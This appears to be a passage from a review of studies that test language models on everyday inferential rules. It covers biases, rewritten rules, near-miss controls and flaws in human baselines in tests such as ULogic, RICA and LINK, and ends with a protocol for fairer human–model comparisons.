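The two newer models did no better than the older ones, although Liu and colleagues gave them no worked examples, which may have lowered their scores. The last two columns also show that memory of particular facts cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 still scored 70 on one group of items and 2 on the other after placeholders replaced the names. The groups must differ in some other way, perhaps because well-known conclusions also tend to have general predicates, such as "is found in", which a model may accept for any names.

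Liu and colleagues made some use of the bias. They had the model replace the names in a premise to make it true, usually in about ten different ways, then asked it about each version and averaged the answers. If the premise is true and the inference is valid, the conclusion is also true, so a model that only checks the conclusion will tend to answer correctly. Llama 3's overall score rose from 37 to 51, and its score on the items where the bias hurts rose to 24. But the method only checks a rule against examples, and a conclusion can be true in all ten without following from the premise. It also made the frequency bias worse, because the model chose popular names.

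There is less evidence on models from 2025. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports frequency bias in four models: two versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All four scored 8 to 14 points lower when word frequency pointed to the wrong answer. The paper does not test for attestation bias.

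No published study seems to have repeated the test with unrelated premises on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether such a model would still be twice as likely to accept a false inference. McKenna and colleagues report similar errors in GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues later tested with ULogic. GPT-4o gives some reason to expect improvement, since it followed most of RuleBench's false rules about everyday life when instructed to.

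### Invented things and reworded axioms

Another way to prevent a model from remembering facts is to ask about things that do not exist. Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *RICA*, built a test of this kind from rules that they call commonsense axioms. They wrote templates in first-order logic and filled them with information from ConceptNet, Wikipedia and ATOMIC, a collection of everyday if-then statements. One axiom is that if A is B's lawyer, A knows more about law than B:

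```
Rel(A, B, lawyer)  →  More(Prop(A, know_law), Prop(B, know_law))
```

A program then turned the axioms into sentences, replacing A and B with random strings of letters such as "prindag" and "fluberg". The model has to choose between two opposite words. For example, if a prindag is smaller than a fluberg, is it more or less likely to fit into the fluberg?

Each axiom appears in several wordings with the same logic. Some of these reverse the correct word:

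| Wording | Correct word |
|---|---|
| A is smaller than B, so A is ... likely to fit into B | more |
| A is smaller than B, so A is ... likely to contain B | less |
| A is smaller than B, so B is ... likely to fit into A | less |

Zhou and colleagues say a model understands an axiom only if it does as well as people on all the wordings of that axiom. They generated 257,000 sentences and had people check 10,000 of them. They also had people write 1,600 sentences that were more varied, based on 80 axioms.

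Without training on the task, five models of the time, including BERT and GPT-2, scored around 50%, the same as guessing. Twenty people who had not helped to build the test scored 91.7% by majority vote on a sample of about 130 sentences. A majority vote can score higher than a typical individual, but the participants agreed well (0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If three people judged each sentence and both answers were equally common, the average person differed from the majority about 6% of the time and so scored at least 86%.

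The models strongly preferred positive words, and were much more accurate when the right word was "more" or "easier" than when it was "less" or "harder". Zhou and colleagues found that the positive words were about five times as common in books as the negative ones. This bias is simpler than tone matching, because the models favoured a positive conclusion whatever the premise. It resembles GPT-4's advantage on ULogic's positive conclusions, but RICA gives a clearer result because many of its sentences have the same logic with the opposite answer.

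After training on 40,000 examples, the best models scored close to 90% on the generated sentences, but every model stayed near 50% on the human-written ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the patterns of the program that wrote the sentences. A score of 50% need not mean random guessing, because a model that recognises the axiom but ignores the rewording will also score 50% where half the wordings reverse the answer. The human-written sentences may also have differed in subject matter, so the drop does not show exactly what the models had failed to learn.

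Scores hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues replaced the invented words with ordinary first names in sentences about social situations, so the invented words were not the main problem.

Some of the axioms are only defaults. In one example, a prindag that is lighter than a fluberg should float more, but a pebble is lighter than a log and sinks. Such exceptions are less of a problem here than in ULogic, because a careful respondent choosing between "more" and "less" can pick whichever word is usually right without accepting that the rule always holds.

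### Answers from base models

All five models in RICA, as well as LLaMA and PaLM in the study by McKenna and colleagues, were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to drawing conclusions about reasoning from such models. A base model produces a likely continuation of a text, which may not be a correct answer. For example, a textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A model that imitates this by writing a wrong answer has done what it was trained to do, so counting the answer as a reasoning error is misleading.

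Chan and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of prompt. Both start by stating that if Ann had lunch, Sam made dinner, and both end with the word "Therefore". In between, one states that Ann had lunch, which implies that Sam made dinner. The other states that Sam made dinner, which implies nothing about Ann.

A model can complete either prompt by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it:

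| Second statement | Name used only once | Completion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann had lunch | Sam | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Sam made dinner | Ann | Ann had lunch | No |

They ran 7,600 prompts of each kind on 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models usually gave the copied completion for both kinds. The exceptions tended to produce garbled versions of the same sentence, for example with the wrong tense, so they did not avoid the fallacy either.

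This result also makes base models' correct answers weaker evidence that they grasp the rules, because the same copying produced both valid and invalid conclusions. Chan and colleagues did not test models trained to follow instructions, so the result does not show whether such training removes the pattern. They acknowledge that the two kinds of model are not sharply distinct, since companies often include questions with correct answers in the text used to train base models.

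The objection considerably weakens RICA's results for untrained models. It has less force against the results after training, because Zhou and colleagues trained the models to choose the correct word and the models still failed on the human-written sentences. It also does little to weaken McKenna and colleagues' main finding, because GPT-3.5 had been through instruction training and had the largest attestation effect of the three models.

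### Near misses for the allergy rule

None of these controls shows whether a model has noticed how the facts in a rule fit together. For that, researchers need near misses, which are wrong rules that differ from a correct one in a single respect. Here is a set for the allergy rule:

| Change | Resulting rule | What a model may have ignored if it accepts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a fact | If Person X is allergic to Substance Z, X cannot eat Food Y | Whether the food contains the substance |
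| Unlink the facts | If X is allergic to Substance Z and Food Y contains Substance W, X cannot eat Y | Whether it is the same substance |
| Swap the roles | If X is allergic to Food Z and Food Z contains Food Y, X cannot eat Y | Which food contains the other |
| Use the converse | If X cannot eat Food Y and Y contains Substance Z, X is allergic to Z | Which way the inference goes |
| Change a type | If X is allergic to Substance Z and Facility Y contains Z, Y is unsafe for X | What kind of thing Y is |

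Ana's allergy to peanuts refutes most of these rules. She can eat plain rice, which refutes the first two. She cannot eat satay, which contains salt, but she is not allergic to salt, so the converse fails. She can also shop safely in a supermarket that sells peanuts.

Directly swapping the roles would have a substance containing a food, which a model could reject merely because it sounds odd. The swapped rule in the table avoids this by making Z a food as well. In its correct counterpart, if X is allergic to Food Z and Food Y contains Food Z, then X cannot eat Y. For example, someone allergic to bread because of the wheat cannot eat a bread pudding, but can eat the salt in the bread. The two rules have exactly the same words and tone, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other must have used the order of the variables.

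Changing a type needs similar care. If Food Y became Vehicle Y in the original rule, the conclusion would be that X cannot eat a vehicle, which is true of everyone. The table therefore uses "unsafe for", which makes sense for both foods and buildings.

Testing the converse of a rule is a good way to expose a model that treats any two related statements as equivalent. It is less useful for ruling out reliance on word frequency, because a model biased toward inferences from rare words to common ones may reject the converse for that reason. A test therefore also needs valid rules that go from common words to rarer ones.

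A model could pass all five near misses by rejecting anything that looks unusual. The set should therefore include harmless changes too, such as swapping the order of the two facts, renaming the variables or adding that the person owns a bicycle. A model would get credit only if it accepted the original and every harmless version and rejected every near miss. With five near misses, the original and three harmless versions, random guessing would succeed about once in 500 attempts.

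ULogic has none of these near misses, because its twins change only the conclusion. Wang and colleagues could have made the test harder by keeping some of the wrong rules they discarded, as SherLIiC does. A program could produce most of the changes from the symbolic forms, but people would still have to check the results, because some changed rules remain correct. For example, swapping A and B in "A is married to B" doesn't change its meaning.

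### Deleting and rewriting rules

A related method changes the rules in a prompt and checks whether the model's conclusions change when they should. *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* (Bao and Fu, 2025) used short problems about a person called Anne, who is green or blue. Green people and blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. It follows that Anne is cold, rough, young and nice.

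They trained three small models on 80 such problems and tested them on changed versions. In one, they deleted a redundant rule, which leaves every conclusion in place. In another, they deleted an essential one. In a third, they added a fact that contradicts the conclusions. They also rewrote rules in logically equivalent ways, using up to five laws of logic at once. BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama all had identical scores:

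| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Redundant rule deleted | 100% |
| Rules rewritten | 100% |
| Essential rule deleted | 25% |
| Contradiction added | 0% |

Always answering "true" would explain Bao and Fu's results more simply than their conclusion that the models recognise equivalent rules but cannot cope with missing or conflicting information. In their published example, "true" is the correct answer to all four questions in the original, after a redundant deletion and after a rewrite, so a model that always gave it would score 100% in each case. If the deletion of a needed rule removes the one from cold to rough, only "Anne is cold" still follows, and the model would score 25%. After the contradiction, the correct answer in the key is "false" for all four questions, so the model would score 0%.

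The pattern may not hold for every problem. A later version of the paper describes a sample of the original questions in which about half the answers are "false". But a score of 25% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing alone cannot explain it, and three different models are unlikely to have the same scores in every condition by chance. Separate scores for true and false answers would settle the question.

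The contradiction test also depends on a convention that the models could not have learned. Bao and Fu mark every conclusion as false when the premises conflict, whereas in classical logic every conclusion would follow.

Frontier models do much worse on rewritten rules than these small models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, gave OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B problems that require several rules, then rewrote the rules with three laws of logic. For a simple rule about Ana, two of the rewrites would look like this:

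```
Original:              If Ana is allergic to peanuts, she cannot eat satay.
Material implication:  Ana is not allergic to peanuts, or she cannot eat satay.
Double negation:       If it is not true that Ana is not allergic to peanuts,
                       she cannot eat satay.
```

The models changed their answers in 21% to 37.5% of cases, and accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Asking the same question twice produced far fewer changes, so randomness explains little of this. Explaining the laws in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

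The rewritten sentences are clumsy, and some of the drop in accuracy probably occurs because they are harder to read. To check this, Liu, Dong and colleagues compared two rewritten versions. o3's answers changed from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases between the two versions, and from wrong to right in 10.8%. If one version were simply harder, most changes would go in one direction.

The models had to apply the rule, so they should have treated both versions alike. If Ana is allergic to peanuts, both versions imply that she cannot eat satay, however one understands "if". An everyday "if" means more than "not, or", which would be a good reason to treat the versions differently if the models had been judging whether a rule is correct.

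### Does training on rules teach them?

Wang and colleagues also used ULogic to train Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on nearly 40,000 exercises made from 10,703 rules. The model learned to write a conclusion for a given premise, fill in a missing part of a premise, and write whole premises for a given conclusion.

GPT-4 then rated the accuracy of its output on new rules from 1 to 3:

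| Task | Trained Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the conclusion | 2.44 | 2.53 | 2.38 |
| Complete the premise | 2.78 | 2.72 | 1.57 |
| Write the premise | 2.34 | 2.77 | 1.91 |

The small model clearly learned to write rules in ULogic's style. But ULogic's longer rules reuse the same linking rules, so many of the "new" rules probably shared parts with the training rules. GPT-4 also wrote the original rules, which makes it a questionable judge.

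Wang and colleagues then had the trained model write rules or explanations for questions from other commonsense tests, and added its output to the prompts of two ordinary chat models. The table shows how many percentage points each chat model gained.

| Test | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Social IQa | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| LINK, common cases | +14.7 | +12.5 |
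| LINK, rare cases | +14.2 | +9.2 |
| PIQA | 0 | +3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +3.5 | −4.0 |

The gains are modest except on LINK, which is also built from rules and so most resembles ULogic. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have been trained on PIQA's questions, and that CommonsenseQA 2.0 requires unusual facts more than rules. The second explanation does not fit Mistral, which improved on CommonsenseQA 2.0.

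The experiment measures whether the rules are useful hints. Mistral-7B was trained on ULogic, but only chat models without that training answered the questions. A fair comparison would also include hints from Mistral-7B before it was trained, since any relevant explanation might help.

Cheng and colleagues tested more directly what a model learns from such training. They trained their four models on pairs of statements that are logically valid but often contrary to fact, so that memorising facts would not help. They then compared the models' scores on items where word frequency points to the right answer with their scores on items where it points to the wrong one.

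| Model | Frequency helps, before → after | Frequency hurts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

Almost all the improvement is on items where frequency helps. Mistral 7B gained 18 points on those and less than 2 on the others. If the models had learned the rules themselves, they should have improved on both kinds. An overall average would have hidden this difference and made the training look like a success.

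Training can also make a model keep its answer when a change in the rules should alter it. In the later version of Bao and Fu's paper, Qwen2-1.5B received extra training to give the same answer to equivalent rules. Its accuracy on rules with several rewrites rose from 64% to 99%, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 59% after an essential deletion and from 100% to 34% with contradictions. A further stage, in which a program checked each answer and rewarded correct ones, brought the deletion and contradiction scores back to 100%, but accuracy on the rewrites dropped to 77%. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 100% on all three after the same stage, though only on new problems of the same kind as those it had trained on.

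## Comparing models with people

Wang and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 grasps inferential rules less well than people do. This conclusion depends on their human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same test. A baseline can make a model look worse than it is if people get easier questions or more help, or if they resemble the people who decided which answers are correct. It can also hide differences, because a model and a person with the same score may have answered for different reasons.

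### ULogic's baseline

Wang and colleagues recruited participants for the human baseline through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Like the annotators who had checked the rules, applicants first had to judge three test cases correctly. The two groups did not overlap, but they filled in the same form. The researchers do not report how many people took part, and they show people's scores only in bar charts.

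The three test cases probably screened out some careful people as well as careless ones. Someone who reads "entails" as a logician would may reject an everyday rule that the researchers accept, and so be excluded from the baseline group. Those who passed were more likely to share the researchers' standard. Models did not have to qualify, but they saw two worked examples before each question.

To get credit, both people and models had to accept a rule and reject its counterpart. But people answered only one wording of the question, while each model's score is an average over five wordings, some of them stricter.

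The annotators who checked the rules spent about half a minute on each one. If the baseline group worked at a similar pace, their scores could have been lower because they had little time to work through long rules, or higher because they had little time to think of exceptions.

### Testing people on rules that people had approved

A primitive rule entered ULogic only if three annotators all accepted it. The baseline group then judged rules from this collection, and accepting a rule counted as correct. People who resembled the annotators were therefore likely to do well.

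A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose all the candidate rules are correct, but half are clear and half are debatable. Each annotator accepts 95% of the clear rules and 60% of the debatable ones, independently of the others. The chance that all three accept a rule is 0.95³, or 86%, if it is clear and 0.60³, or 22%, if it is debatable. Most of the debatable rules disappear:

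| | Clear | Debatable | Share that a new person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Rules that all three annotators accepted | 80% | 20% | 88% |

Selecting rules this way raises people's score by more than 10 points, although nobody has become better at judging rules. A model that also accepts 77.5% of the candidates, but whose rejections are unrelated to people's, would still accept 77.5% of the selected rules, so it would seem that much worse than people.

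GPT-4 had a similar advantage, since it wrote the candidate rules and rejected about a fifth of those it judged before any person saw them. This should have raised its score in the test, but not the scores of the two GPT-3.5 models, which had no part in the selection. GPT-4 still rejected some of the rules in the test, possibly because it was instructed during filtering to judge by "commonsense knowledge in realistic scenarios", while none of the five test wordings mentions common sense. Some rules had also changed since GPT-4 approved them, because a later step varied their predicates.

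People's lead over the models was largest on complex rules. The annotators' selection cannot easily explain this, because they checked only the primitive rules. For the compositional rules in the test, the researchers themselves decided what counted as correct. This was also human judgment, but the researchers had designed the rules and knew what each was supposed to mean.

The charts also leave out the margin of error that comes from testing only 150 rules per bar. For a true score of 80%, it is about 6 points either way:

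```
standard error  =  √(0.80 × 0.20 / 150)  =  0.033
95% range       =  80% ± 1.96 × 3.3 points  =  80% ± 6.4 points
```

The error lines on the bars show how much a model's score varied between the five wordings. A model that scored 79%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 81% would have a very short error line, but it could easily score 75% or 85% on a different set of 150 rules. The difference between two bars is even less certain, with a margin of error of about 9 points if both true scores are 80% and the samples are separate. People's scores also depend on who took part, and testing more rules does not remove that uncertainty.

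### Thirteen questions for models, one for people

The dataset LINK appears to show a much larger gap. Li, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of the Long-Tail*, built it to test whether models can handle rare examples as well as common ones. (They use the name LINK for their method and LINT for the dataset, but Wang and colleagues call the dataset LINK.)

They started with 417 typed rules, 149 about people and 268 about objects. They devised the conditions by hand, using time, place, physical properties, and effects such as allergies and cures. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, then suggested narrower types and more suitable verbs. For a rule about minimum ages, for example, it suggested vehicles, firearms and tattoo equipment. Their version of the allergy rule has three facts in its premise:

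```
is_allergic_to(Person X, Food allergen A)
& is_one_type_of(Ingredient Z, Food allergen A)
& is_ingredient_in(Ingredient Z, Dish B)
    → is_not_able_to_eat(Person X, Dish B)
```

Li and colleagues turned the rules into instances by filling in one variable at a time. If Ingredient Z was butter, InstructGPT listed dishes that contain butter. A second model checked that each answer was of the right type and made the fact true. A third model estimated how likely each sentence was as a piece of text. They kept the more likely sentences as common instances and the less likely ones as rare instances, about 54,000 of each.

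LINK's finished statements include only the facts about Person X or the main object. For example, the premise may be that a person is allergic to dairy, and the conclusion that the person cannot eat ice cream. The reader has to know that ice cream contains dairy. LINK therefore tests knowledge of particular things as well as the rule that connects them, whereas ULogic's questions state all the facts and keep the variables.

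Three workers judged each of 4,000 statements, and the majority verdict became the answer key. Li and colleagues removed statements with the wrong types, which left about 1,900 common and 1,900 rare ones. They tested the models on 13 wordings of each statement and gave credit only if all 13 answers were right. Seventeen other workers provided the human baseline. They answered one question about each statement, could use search engines but not AI chatbots, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

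GPT-4 scored 23.6% on common instances and 18.7% on rare ones, while people scored 83.1% and 82.4%. The other two models, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, scored below 3%.

These figures do not compare the same thing. GPT-4 failed at least one wording for 76.4% of the common statements. If it failed all 13 wordings each time, its average accuracy per wording would also be 23.6%. If it failed only one each time, the average would be 94.1%:

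```
lowest possible average   =  23.6%
highest possible average  =  23.6% + 76.4% × 12/13  =  94.1%
```

An appendix to the paper gives the actual averages for each domain. The last row gives approximate totals, calculated by weighting those averages by the number of statements in each domain. These numbers can be worked out from the published percentages.

| Domain | Common: GPT-4, all 13 right | Common: GPT-4, average | Common: people | Rare: GPT-4, all 13 right | Rare: GPT-4, average | Rare: people |
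|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | 9.2% | 67.1% | 82.3% | 7.2% | 63.4% | 82.5% |
| Time | 36.9% | 83.1% | 84.7% | 28.1% | 79.0% | 83.2% |
| Outcomes and effects | 41.2% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 33.4% | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| Location | 2.9% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 3.4% | 67.1% | 67.4% |
| All | 23.6% | about 75% | 83.1% | 18.7% | about 72% | 82.4% |

On common instances, the gap between GPT-4 and people shrinks from almost 60 points to about 8. It nearly disappears in the domains of time and of outcomes and effects. It remains large only for physical properties, which include statements such as "a piano cannot fit in a bag that is too small for a clarinet."

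The strict scoring reveals a real weakness. On the common statements that GPT-4 failed, it was still right in about nine of the 13 wordings on average, so its answer often depended on the wording. An average of 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always said yes would score about 50%. But nobody tested people for the same weakness. If a person is right 83% of the time and their mistakes are independent across wordings, they will get all 13 right only 9% of the time. If their mistakes are always on the same statements, they will get all 13 right 83% of the time. People would probably be closer to 83%, but the study by Li and colleagues cannot show this.

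Strict readers also lose credit on some wordings. All three models did much worse when the prompt asked whether the premise entails the conclusion than when it asked whether the premise entails the opposite. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the models reject too many correct conclusions. But a respondent who accepts only what is certain would answer no to both questions and produce the same pattern. In one of their examples, Person X is 17 years and 8 months old, and the conclusion is that X cannot consume bourbon. GPT-4 lost credit for answering no because it didn't know which country's drinking age applied.

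A related flaw is that the answer key treated a premise as contradicting a conclusion whenever most workers decided that the conclusion did not follow. But workers were instructed to answer no if the conclusion "may not necessarily be true", which includes cases that the premise leaves open. In those cases, a model had to accept the opposite conclusion to get credit. About one in nine of the rare statements was marked as not following, so this flaw can explain only a small part of the gap.

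People did about equally well on common and rare instances, but they could use search engines to look up anything they did not know, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 had to rely on memory. Its average was only about 3 points lower on rare instances, falling from 75% to 72%, although its score for getting all 13 wordings right fell by about a fifth. LINK is weak evidence that people reason better about unfamiliar things, because it mainly compares people who can look up facts with a model that can't.

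### What people mean by "if"

LINK and ULogic count an answer as correct if people agree with it. For everyday default rules, that may be the only workable standard. But people draw logically invalid conclusions from if-sentences, and a model that avoids those conclusions will look less human.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* compares 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each model answered three lists of questions in every language, while each person answered one list, so the two groups gave about the same number of answers.

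They used two kinds of if-sentence. If Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, most people infer that he will not get it otherwise. But if there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, the pizza is presumably there whether he is hungry or not. Linguists call sentences of this second kind biscuit conditionals, after a well-known example about biscuits. The important questions concerned cases in which the condition was false:

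| Situation | Answer counted as correct | People who gave it | Strict logic | Reading "if" as "only if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawn has not been mowed. Did Paul get €50? | No | More than 88% | Undetermined | No |
| John is not hungry. Is there pizza in the oven? | Yes | 57% | Undetermined | No |

Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed strict logic, so they lost points on both kinds of question. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, read every "if" as "only if". Llama correctly answered 97% of questions like the one about the lawn but only 17% of those like the one about the pizza. The researchers conclude that neither group reasons like people, who interpret "if" differently depending on the sentence.

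That is a fair conclusion about conversation, but the test does not show which models apply rules better. Reading "if" as "only if" would be a mistake for the allergy rule, because Ana may be unable to eat a dish safely even if she has no allergy to anything in it, for instance because the chicken is raw. Llama is closer to people than GPT-5 is by this test's standard, although reading "if" this way would lead to worse conclusions about Ana.

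The scoring may also have put models that gave careful answers at a disadvantage. The researchers sorted people's written answers into true, false and undetermined, but sorted models' answers only into true and false, so a model's reply that the sentence does not settle the matter had no category of its own. The 57% figure also means that 43% of people's answers to the pizza questions counted as wrong.

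The 313 people do not represent everyone, because the researchers excluded 51 of the original 364 participants for missing too many simple check questions or for reporting a language disorder, speech therapy or being neurodivergent. The 25 models range from a small question-answering system to GPT-5, so their average does not describe any model that people use.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* found an even clearer conflict between human answers and theory. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" suggests only that he has a wetsuit if he dives. According to the theories the researchers start from, when the condition is unrelated to the presupposition, listeners tend to take the presupposition as true whether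 or not the condition holds.

The researchers collected ratings from 120 people and four models for 90 such sentences, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). They then had another model, Claude Haiku 4, check the four models' written reasoning against yes-or-no questions drawn from linguistic theory. In the version shown here, each sentence came with a short background detail, such as where the person was from. A correlation of 1 means that a model ranked the sentences exactly as people did.

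| Model | Rating, relevant condition | Rating, irrelevant condition | Correlation with people | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.00 | 5.73 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.87 | 0.26 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 6.17 | Not significant | 63% |

The small Qwen model's rankings of the sentences were closest to people's, though the correlation was fairly weak, and it had the lowest checklist score. GPT-5 had the highest checklist score, but its ratings did not reliably follow people's. The researchers suspect the small models match people by relying on word associations, though they note that the larger models may simply be better at explaining themselves.

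GPT-5's ratings are easier to defend than the comparison with people suggests. After reading that Sara will bring her wetsuit if she likes coffee, GPT-5 gave a 6 to the claim that she has a wetsuit. People gave lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant, especially for things that few people own. But the instructions told everyone to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, and a reliable speaker would not mention Sara's wetsuit if she had none. The theory also predicts the higher ratings that GPT-5 and Gemini gave when the condition was irrelevant.

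When researchers can calculate the best possible answer, they can use it as the standard instead of people's opinions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) does this with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then guesses which one is different. Even perfect play succeeds in only 67.8% of games, because the evidence is sometimes misleading. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best models.

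The 61% is close to the maximum, though without the calculation it might look like poor reasoning. Guiomar and colleagues also used the calculation to separate two skills. Several models that reasoned at length were at least as good as people at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to try. This approach works for inferential rules only if the rules are strict.

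### When people keep disagreeing

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether people disagree about entailment only because some of them are careless, in which case more answers would reveal the correct one. They took sentence pairs from five existing datasets and asked 50 people to judge each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable participants left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

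They then compared two explanations of the ratings. If there is one true answer and the rest is noise, the ratings should form a single cluster around it. If people interpret the sentences differently, there may be several clusters. The researchers fitted both patterns to some of the ratings and checked how well each predicted ten others. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% of pairs had a second one that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The extra clusters generally helped predict the ten other ratings, so they were not just noise. For example, people were divided over whether swatting something means hitting it with force.

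People disagreed more when they were given more context. In a further experiment, they judged single words, sentences, or a sentence after a paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Long texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. But the ratings also divided more strongly into groups for sentences and paragraphs than for single words, and tiredness should spread ratings out rather than group them.

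Lasting disagreement changes the meaning of a human baseline. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a fifth of the questions and 95 to 5 on the rest, and the key follows the majority. The average person then scores 90%:

```
0.8 × 95%  +  0.2 × 70%  =  90%
```

A model that always predicts the majority answer would score 100%, but it would outscore people only because it is better at guessing what most of them think. People scored 83% on LINK, and some of the other 17% of their answers may have been reasonable ones that the majority did not share. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore propose testing whether a model can predict the whole spread of human answers.

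People can agree on an answer even when the question is unclear. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examined sentence pairs that about 100 people had labelled, and found that people sometimes settle on the same reading of a sentence that has several. Small additions to a conclusion also affected people's answers. Seven people accepted the added detail that equipment was available "all year round", while 32 accepted the added word "American" in another example.

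*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) recommends detecting such ambiguities and rewriting the sentences before judging them. For the allergy rule, people and models could judge "cannot safely eat" and "is physically unable to eat" separately.

### The same conditions for both

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks for "species-fair" comparisons, a term he borrows from research on animals and infants. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised, which suggests that they know something about gravity. They also drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they do this because they have poor control of their hands, so a fair test has to measure their knowledge in another way.

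Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. This made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each. He writes mainly about image recognition, but the advice also applies to rules. In LINK, researchers could have taken away people's search engines or given one to GPT-4. In ULogic, researchers could have asked people the same five questions as the models, or given the models the form that people used. Adapting the task is riskier, because researchers may remove a difficulty that is part of the ability they want to measure.

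Researchers often examine a machine's failures closely but give much less attention to how they choose and score people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that this can lead to "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Claiming that people grasp the rules and models do not would be an example, because people also made mistakes in ULogic and did worse on longer rules.

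A reporting standard can expose some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. For a human baseline, it lists the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the resources they could use, their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment. LINK's description of its human baseline covers most of these items, but ULogic's omits the number of participants, and readers have to estimate their scores from charts.

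### A protocol for judging everyday rules

A fair comparison on everyday rules could follow these steps:

1. Use the same questions. Give people and models the same rules, instructions and worked examples. Assign each person one wording of each rule at random, and compare people's average with the models' average over all wordings. To measure consistency, ask some people again a week later in a different wording.
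2. Use the same scoring. If a model must accept a rule and reject its twin, a person must do so too. Give both the option to answer that the premise does not settle the matter.
3. Provide the same aids. Allow search for both or for neither, and let both think before answering.
4. Make the key independently. Use a program for strict rules. For defaults, define "normally" and ask people who know the subject, such as allergists for the allergy rule. Don't drop a rule because annotators disagree about it.
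5. Report disagreement. Publish each person's score and how people divided on each rule, not only a majority vote like the one behind RICA's human score.
6. Calculate paired intervals. Compare people and models rule by rule, because some rules are harder for everyone.

For the last step, suppose one person and one model each judge the same 150 rules:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
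| Person right | 106 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 19 |

The person scores 84% and the model 74%. If we treated the scores as coming from separate sets of rules, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference would run from about 1 to 19 points. But only the 25 rules on which exactly one of them was right affect the difference:

```
difference      =  (20 − 5) / 150  =  10 points
standard error  =  √(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)² / 150) / 150  =  3.2 points
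95% interval    =  10 ± 6.3 points, or about 4 to 16
```

The paired interval is about a third narrower and requires no extra data, but it still describes only this person and this model. To draw a conclusion about people in general, researchers need answers from many people and an interval that also accounts for the differences between them.
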